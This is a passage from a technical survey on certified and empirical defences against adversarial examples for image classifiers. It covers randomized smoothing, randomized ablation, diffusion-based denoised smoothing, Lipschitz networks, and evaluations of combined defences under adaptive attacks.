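Because such an f could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be very large, non-differentiable or random.

The formula can be checked on the two-feature classifier with the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6. The input (0.60, 0.50) has score 0.20, so its l2 distance from the boundary is 0.20/√13, or 0.055. With σ = 0.1, 71% of the noisy copies vote for class A, and the formula also gives a radius of 0.055. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certificate is exact for every linear classifier, and that smoothing leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged, so here smoothing measures the existing robustness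 without adding any. PGD's adversarial example at (0.55, 0.55) is 0.071 from the original input, outside the certified radius, and the vote misclassifies it.

Smoothing changes a neural network's predictions. Adversarial examples near x may be easy to find but make up only a small fraction of the noisy copies of x, in which case the other copies determine the majority vote.

### Sampling, abstention and cost

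The exact probabilities are out of reach for a neural network, so the system estimates them. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues do the following:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as A.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and assume that all remaining votes go to one rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A.
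4. If the lower bound is above one half, return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies vote for A, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n):

| Copies, all voting for A | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |

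The assumption in step 3 underestimates the radius when the votes are spread over many classes. If A gets 45% and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, but the procedure abstains. The full formula requires bounds on all the classes at once, and these bounds are looser when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this penalty on ImageNet to that of a problem with three to five classes.

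Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 processor-hours. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The system abstains when the two leading classes are too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

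An attacker can exploit abstention. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to even that the system usually refuses to answer, though it cannot give another class the majority. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a minimum lead instead of a bare majority where such refusals matter.

Sampling also leaves a small chance of error. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, each prediction had at most a 0.1% chance of differing from that of the ideal smoothed classifier. In the worst case, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times would therefore have a 63% chance of getting at least one such error.

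### Randomised ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) applies the same idea to random deletion. It defends against attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount, where the l0 norm counts the changed pixels. For each copy of an image, the system keeps k of the d pixels at random and marks the others as missing. A base classifier trained on such images votes on 10,000 copies.

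Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is identical to the copy that the clean image would have produced with the same mask, so it gets the same vote. The attacker can affect only copies that keep at least one changed pixel, and the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most Δ. The prediction A is safe if

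p_A − Δ > 1/2.

For MNIST, with d = 784, k = 45 and r = 8, the fraction is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) = 0.622.

So Δ = 0.378, and class A needs more than 87.8% of the votes. Keeping fewer pixels lowers this requirement but makes the base classifier less accurate:

| Pixels kept | Votes needed against 8 changed pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certified number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
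| 20 | 68.8% | 90.29% | 3 |
| 45 | 87.8% | 96.72% | 8 |
| 100 | over 100%, so impossible | 98.75% | 4 |

A median of 8 means that, for at least half of all test images, the system provably gives the right answer whichever eight pixels an attacker changes. The median was 7 pixels on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell from 93.02% to 78.25%, and 16 on ImageNet, where it fell from 76.15% to 61.00%. Levine and Feizi also ran a query attack on the MNIST system, which had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 22 for Schott and colleagues' Binary ABS. The true median for the MNIST system is therefore between 8 and 31 pixels.

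How the system marks missing pixels also matters. Levine and Feizi store a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing one as (0, 0), so the network can tell a missing pixel from a black one, which is (0, 1). A competing method replaced the deleted pixels with random values, which look like genuine ones. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value of one pixel on ImageNet. Random feature nullification has a similar ambiguity, because a zero in its input can mean that an event did not occur or that the defence deleted it.

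Researchers are still developing deletion certificates. *AdaptDel* (2025), for example, makes the deletion rate adaptable.

### Why adaptive attacks do not break the certificate

EOT is still the right attack against a smoothed classifier, but the theorem limits how much it can achieve. The theorem bounds the average vote at every point within the radius, however the attacker chooses the point. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the noise distribution. The proof requires only that the system draw its noise independently of the input.

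The defender computes the certificate by counting votes, so it does not depend on an attack having failed. Because the count uses no gradients, obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the certificate.

The bound exists because the randomised copies of a clean image and of its attacked version overlap. If a share q of the two distributions coincides, the attacker can change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. For Gaussian noise, q = 2Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ). For ablation it is 1 − Δ. The overlap differs greatly between defences:

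| Defence | Perturbation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | l2 of 0.5 | 62% |
| Ablation keeping 45 of 784 pixels | 8 pixels | 62% |
| Nullification of 80% of the features | 10 features | 11% |
| Random resizing and padding | a typical adversarial perturbation | practically none |

With a 62% overlap, a class that has 90% of the votes keeps at least 52%. The exact theorem for Gaussian noise guarantees 61%. With random resizing, the attacked image produces a different copy from the clean image under every pattern, so the classifier could misclassify every attacked copy. EOT found perturbations that made it do so.

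Nullification has some overlap, but an attacker who adds ten features can change up to 89% of the votes. For this argument to certify any prediction against ten added features, the defence would have to delete more than 93% of all features and also take a vote.

DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so a vote over its outputs would have a certificate for small l2 perturbations. At level 100 of the schedule described earlier, the noise corresponds to σ = 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74, about ten times σ. The noise distributions around the original and perturbed images then have practically no overlap, so the only evidence for DiffPure's accuracy at this budget is its performance against the attacks that researchers have tried.

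Processing the input after adding noise cannot shrink the overlap, because it gives identical noisy copies the same output or, if it is random, draws their outputs from the same distribution. The bound for randomised discretisation applies this fact to rounding. For the same reason, adding a denoiser after the noise does not shrink the overlap.

### A denoiser before the classifier

Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with strong Gaussian noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed the need for this by putting a purpose-built denoiser in front of an existing classifier:

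f(x + noise) = classifier( denoise(x + noise) ).

The theorem still applies when the denoiser and the classifier are treated together as the base classifier. This makes the method a projection defence with a proof that holds however badly the denoiser works. A bad denoiser only lowers the vote shares, which reduces the radius.

On ImageNet, the purpose-built denoiser certified 33% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained classifier certified 49%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% by using a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser and a standard classifier, without retraining either. For each noisy copy, their system does the following:

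1. Find the diffusion level t whose noise matches σ, which means (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ = σ².
2. Add the noise to the image and multiply the result by √ᾱₜ, to match the format on which the diffusion model was trained.
3. Run the model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.

For σ = 0.5, step 1 gives ᾱₜ = 0.8. Step 2 then multiplies the image by 0.894, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.447.

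Running the diffusion model once is faster and more accurate than removing the noise in many small steps, as DiffPure does. The usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at every step and produces sharp details that can turn the picture into one of something else. A single step gives a blurred but mostly faithful image. Carlini and colleagues got better results than the single step with a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise. With noise of σ = 0.5, it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on the denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also finds that extra denoising steps add randomness. Taking five votes instead of one for each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

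Diffusion models make better denoisers partly because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. On images with noise of σ = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was 60.1% when the first model denoised them and 72.3% when the full-range model did.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Two groups improved on these results with extra training. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to classify noisy images in one pass by teaching it to represent an image in nearly the same way at different noise levels. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model but fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images. They searched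 for the noise that made each image hardest to classify after denoising, much as adversarial training searches for perturbations.

The ImageNet table gives the share of images that each method classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated l2 radius:

| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 33% | 14% | – | – |
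| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are smaller:

| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, no retraining | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
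| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The newer methods help most at large radii, where denoising errors are worst. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points and may not be a real improvement on 71.1%. Their 29% at radius 3.0 is more convincing, since in the same test the score was 22% with fine-tuning on ordinary random noise and 13% with no fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues present their method as better than Carlini and colleagues' at every radius, but they re-ran the older method with a smaller classifier. Carlini and colleagues' original figures are still higher at radii of 0.5 and 1.0.

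These tables flatter every method, because each figure comes from the noise level that suits that radius best. A working system has to choose one level. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show what the choice costs:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

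The classifier alone has a clean accuracy of 88.6%, so the certificates lower this by 6 to 29 points. The zeros occur because no radius can exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 copies.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to let the noise level σ vary between images. The theorem compares two noise distributions with the same σ, so if the system chooses σ from the input, the defender must also prove that an attacker cannot change the choice.

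Plain Gaussian smoothing is hard to improve by changing the noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested a variant that accepts only the noisy copies that fall in a permitted region. Out of 2,000 CIFAR-10.2 images, plain smoothing certified 948 at a radius of 0.2 and 529 at 0.5, while the variant certified at most 892 and 381.

### Cheaper certificates

The main alternative to smoothing is to limit how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If a score that separates two classes can change by at most K times the distance the input moves, no perturbation shorter than the score divided by K can change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network with this limit built into its layers provides a certificate in a single forward pass. The certificate has no sampling error.

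These networks certify fewer images than smoothed classifiers do. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one with two billion parameters, which certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier had certified 54.3% at the same radius, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where Hu and colleagues' best network certified 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still concludes that randomised smoothing scales better to large datasets and certifies more images than the alternatives.

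Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. Lei and colleagues' smaller network takes 6 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies, while Carlini and colleagues' method took 3 minutes 52 seconds in the same test and a multi-step diffusion method took over 52 minutes. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a direct calculation. They report stronger certificates with almost a tenth of the computation, without training on noisy images.

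*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes, then uses a set of test images to calibrate how far to trust its predictions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also avoids most of the sampling by using estimates that take little computation. Both guarantees are statistical and depend on calibration images, so they are weaker than a certificate computed for each input. They hold for new images that resemble the calibration set, but an image that an attacker has already altered may not resemble it.

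### Small radii and one norm

An l2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. Spread over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it allows less than one level each. The usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows changes with an l2 length of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table. To certify a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 copies, σ must be at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white. Adversarially trained networks keep over 40% accuracy under AutoAttack at the 4/255 budget, though without a proof.

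A certificate in one norm can therefore guarantee little in another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified l2 accuracy with accuracy under l-infinity attacks of the same numerical size, but warns that this does not prove the certificate covers those attacks. Ablation has the opposite weakness. Its certificate does not cover an attacker who changes every pixel by one level, because every ablated copy then differs from the matching copy of the original image.

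Several proofs from 2020 suggest that other kinds of noise cannot solve the l-infinity problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) considered noise that has to protect every possible base classifier. They proved that, for an l-infinity budget ε and d input values, the standard deviation of the noise on nearly every value must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. If an image has four times as many pixels, the noise must be twice as strong, and as the pixel count grows, the noise eventually obscures the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that certificates from Gaussian noise already scale with d about as well as those from any other noise.

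These results have a gap because they don't account for the structure of photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are similar. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture therefore remains recognisable under stronger noise. If a picture is enlarged to four times its width and height, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so the defender can use four times the noise and certify four times the l2 radius. But changing every pixel by one level also produces an l2 perturbation four times as long in the larger picture, so the certified l-infinity budget stays the same.

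The l2 radius that Gaussian noise can certify is limited to about 5σ, whatever the dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound under which even this radius appears to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. But the bound is also proportional to the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels. In practice, the base classifier's tolerance for noise limits the l2 radius.

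*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) identifies a possible way around the l-infinity barrier. Its proof covers certificates that use only the probability of a correct vote. A certificate that used more information about the base classifier, such as how the votes change around the input, could in principle cover larger perturbations.

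## Whether defences at several stages add up

Certificates cover only small perturbations, and most defences without one have lost much of their claimed robustness under adaptive attacks. A defender might combine several defences to gain more robustness, for example a purifier at the input, random deletion between the layers and a detector at the end. But in two early combinations, thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained network less robust, and PixelDefend added no robustness to one. These results cast doubt on the usual assumption, which *Keep It Real* describes, that purification methods "should work independently" of any robustness in the classifier.

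### What independence would give

Suppose three defences each stop 70% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of attacks get past all three. This calculation is valid for attacks that don't take the defences into account. But an attacker who knows the defences needs to find only one perturbation that beats all three.

Even if defences fail independently, many perturbations can get past all of them. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can move each of 3,072 values up or down by the full budget, which gives more than 10⁹²⁴ perturbations. If ten defences each let through only one perturbation in a billion, independently of the others, more than 10⁸³⁴ would get past all ten.

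To find one, the attacker combines the defences into a single loss. For a purifier g, a classifier f and two detectors D₁ and D₂, whose scores are high for suspicious inputs, the attacker can minimise

ℓ(f(g(x′))) + c₁ · D₁(x′) + c₂ · D₂(x′),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c₁ and c₂ are weights. The gradient of this sum is the sum of the gradients, so every step takes all the components into account. BPDA and EOT deal with any gradients that are missing or random.

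A combination can still force the attacker to make a larger change. Suppose that beating each defence requires a change of l2 length a, and that the required directions are at right angles. Beating n defences then requires a change of length a√n, or 1.73a for three. If the directions coincide, a change of length a is enough. If the change is measured by its l-infinity norm, the attacker may be able to use different pixels against each defence without making the change any larger. The combination becomes much stronger than its parts only if progress against one defence undoes progress against another, or if the attacker cannot find a usable search direction for at least one of the defences.

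### Ensembles of weak defences

Warren He and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They took 100 random test images from each dataset, kept those that the classifier got right, and searched for the smallest perturbation that would beat each defence. The attacker knew everything about the defences. They tried three combinations:

- **Feature squeezing** was the version that compares the original image with one rounded and one smoothed copy.
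- **Specialists+1** uses one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists that each know only some of them. Its designers chose the specialists' classes according to which digits attacks most often confuse. Disagreement among the classifiers is a sign of an attack.
- **Three detectors** that other researchers had designed separately reject an image if any one of them objects. One examines the image, one the activations of inner layers, and one how unusual the activations of the last hidden layer are.

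The attacks on feature squeezing and specialists+1 succeeded on every image, and the researchers could also evade all three detectors together. The table gives the average l2 length of the perturbations:

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest component alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
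| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, most of the gain from feature squeezing came from rounding to one bit, and adding the smoothed version increased the perturbation an attacker needed by another 23%. The researchers call the resulting l2 distortion of 4.76 very small, but it is over three times the budget of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used on the same dataset. The combination might have been useful against an attacker with that budget.

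On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing's combination of defences was easier to beat than rounding alone, which seems paradoxical. An image that gets past the detector must receive nearly the same class probabilities with and without rounding, so it will usually beat rounding alone too. The attack on rounding alone had therefore missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. The attacked images even had a lower average detector score than the originals (0.168 compared with 0.225), where a lower score means less suspicious.

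To attack the three detectors, the researchers turned them and the classifier into one network with an extra class for "adversarial". If D is the highest of the three detector scores, positive when a detector objects, the extra class gets the score

(D + 1) × (highest class score).

For example, if the highest class score is 5 and D is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and the network flags the image. If D is −0.3, the extra class scores 3.5 and the image passes. An ordinary attack on this network that targets any wrong class except the extra one evades all three detectors.

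He and colleagues also measured how often a perturbation made to evade one detector happened to fool the others:

| Made to evade | Fools the image detector | Fools the inner-layer detector | Fools the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They attribute the combination's weakness to this overlap, but the last row shows that a combination can be weak without it. About four in five perturbations made for the last-layer detector failed against each of the other two, yet the joint search beat all three with a perturbation only about 60% larger than an undefended network required.

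By contrast, *ATHENA* (2020) reports that two or three image transformations are rarely effective against every kind of attack, but that many varied ones can complement each other. Its system trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. This variety helps against fixed attacks when some members of the ensemble resist each one. But an adaptive attacker can attack all the members at once by including them in a single loss function.

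"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent combination that acts at three stages, also failed. Zhang and colleagues broke it on CIFAR-10 and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, from 47.9% to 13.6%.

### Adding a stage to a robust classifier

A fairer test starts with a classifier that is already robust. In their 2022 study of nine test-time defences, Croce and colleagues measured both the defended system and the classifier alone. Five of the nine used a robust classifier. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

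| Added defence | Claimed | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge defence (HD) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Self-supervised reversal | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

The first four made the classifier less robust, and the fifth made no difference. Many of the tests used 1,000 images, so a fall of one or two points could be due to chance, but none of the five produced a measured gain.

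The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness. Of these, only energy-based purification made its classifier much more robust. Activation projection added little robustness and took 59 times as long as the classifier alone. A purifier that makes the classifier's predictions agree for differently altered copies of an image had a claimed accuracy of 51.02% but scored 3.7%, and it took 518 times as long as the classifier alone. The last defence changes an image with a single gradient step so that a second network is less likely to classify it as adversarial. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 65.07% to 12.6%, compared with 7.7% for its classifier alone.

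AID-purifier can appear to help a classifier while making it less robust. It changes the input until a second network no longer classifies it as adversarial. Against perturbations made for the classifier alone, it raised accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0%, but against perturbations made for both the classifier and the purifier, accuracy fell to 43.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 32.3% under the first attack but fell to 18.2% under the second. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the purifier raised accuracy from 10.5% to 25.0% even under a longer direct attack. But that classifier was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues exceeded 40% with standard adversarial training.

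A fault in the tests inflated some of the claims. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it cannot fool a model. Researchers who ran it on a robust classifier and passed the results to the defended system were therefore mostly testing clean images. SODEF, which passes features through a layer designed to damp small disturbances, scored 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead passed on the most damaging perturbations they had found, whether or not these had fooled the classifier.

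The anti-adversary defence could not have worked, because it alters the input to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts, which leaves the prediction unchanged. This interferes with attacks that use the classifier's scores, but an attack that used only the predicted labels had the same result, 66.6%, with and without the defence.

One likely reason an extra input stage can do harm is that it can enlarge the perturbation, as a projection can. HD can change each value by up to 8/255, as can the attacker, so the classifier can receive an image up to 16/255 from the original, although it was trained for changes of only up to 8/255.

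### Diffusion purifiers with adversarial training

Diffusion purifiers change images much more. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together, but they had used the adjoint method for their attack. Lee and Kim repeated the test on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, using PGD with EOT at 8/255:

| Classifier | No purifier | Noise level 100 | Noise level 200 |
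|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The better classifier lost 16 points, and at the higher noise level the two classifiers were almost equal. A classifier with no adversarial training scored 50% to 51% when a purifier at that level processed its inputs first. The purifier cancelled nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, probably because that training had not covered the large changes a purifier makes. *Keep It Real* also found that learned compression made robust models less accurate.

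Combining *LightPure* (2024), a fast purifier for mobile phones, with adversarial training slightly improved robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy. The attacker in that test did not know about the purifier, and AID-purifier had also looked helpful against an attacker who did not know about it.

Some designers now apply adversarial training to the purifier, so the two methods are no longer independent, with mixed results. *PurSAMERE* compares versions of Liu and colleagues' purifier under a BPDA attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16% for the version that adds no fresh noise during denoising, but only from 16.8% to 17.09% for the version that does. *DBLP* trains its purifier on attacks against the classifier it will protect. It reports average leads over earlier methods of 1.14, 0.64 and 0.04 points under three attacks, which are small gains for a purifier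 fitted to one classifier.

### The current baseline

Any added stage has to improve on the best adversarially trained networks. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is very large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its entry dates from 2024, and the leaderboard lists nothing newer. Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017 ranks 79th. The best purifier in Dou and colleagues' July 2026 comparison reached 62.13%, more than 11 points below the leader.

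The leaderboard also includes a few adversarially trained networks with a stage added afterwards. MeanSparse removes small deviations of the activations from their average, on the theory that these matter more to an attack than to the correct prediction. The table compares these systems with the networks they are based on, and includes one result from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100:

| Added stage | Network alone | With the stage, AutoAttack | With the stage, strongest known attack |
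|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the stage seems to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under an attack adapted to the stage. For MeanSparse, that attack was a self-tuning PGD with BPDA. In the first and last cases, the difference from the network alone is too small to show that the stage did harm.

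MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust network with those of a more accurate ordinary one. This recovers much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, with little reduction in robustness, but it does not make the system more robust than its robust member. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading adversarially trained network.

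*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training, the baseline, scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack not used in training. A defender facing such attacks has reason to add other defences, but the combinations tested so far provide no additional protection against a white-box attacker.

### When the attacker lacks the weights

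Combined defences do better if the attacker cannot compute gradients through the whole system. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against an attacker who has some or all of the training data and can query the system for its predicted labels. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels, computes perturbations for it and submits the perturbed images to the real system. The perturbation budget was 0.05 (about 13/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

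On each dataset, seven of the nine defences added less than 25 percentage points to the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack. Two ensemble-based defences, a JPEG variant, a compression network, k-winners and a method based on random resizing stayed below that mark on both datasets, and several did worse than no defence in some tests.

Three defences passed the mark on at least one dataset:

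- **Buffer Zones (BUZz)** gives each of several classifiers its own fixed, secret image transformation and rejects the input unless all of them agree. With eight classifiers, it added 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST, but lowered clean accuracy by about 17 and 16 points.
- **The Odds Are Odd**, a detector that examines how the class scores change when it adds noise to the image, added up to 31.9 points on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST it added only 2.3 on average.
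- **BaRT**, the barrage of random transformations, passed the mark only on Fashion-MNIST, where the version with six transformations lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Eight transformations did no better than four or six. On CIFAR-10, the version with ten reduced clean accuracy to about 48%.

Only detectors, and transformations strong enough to require retraining, kept some benefit. BUZz combines the two and had the largest gains, so it is the best evidence that defences can add up. Mahmood and colleagues point out that detection also deprives the attacker of information, because a rejected query returns no class label for training the substitute model.

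One reason for caution about this result is that Mahmood and two of the other researchers also designed BUZz. Querying the system made the attack more successful against almost every defence, but not against the eight-classifier version of BUZz, so the attack may have failed to adapt to it. The study also left out attacks that rely on queries alone. The protection depends on the attacker not learning the transformations, which the defender cannot replace without retraining the classifiers.

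Keeping a defence secret helps less if it resembles a public one. In the transfer test by Wang and colleagues, perturbations made with one small diffusion purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against filters, JPEG and other diffusion purifiers, without any queries to the target. Switching at random between such purifiers would gain little, because one perturbation can beat most of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers should seek defences with different weaknesses, rather than only strengthening each one. They did not test whether perturbations made for a purifier also fool adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show how far those two families share weaknesses.
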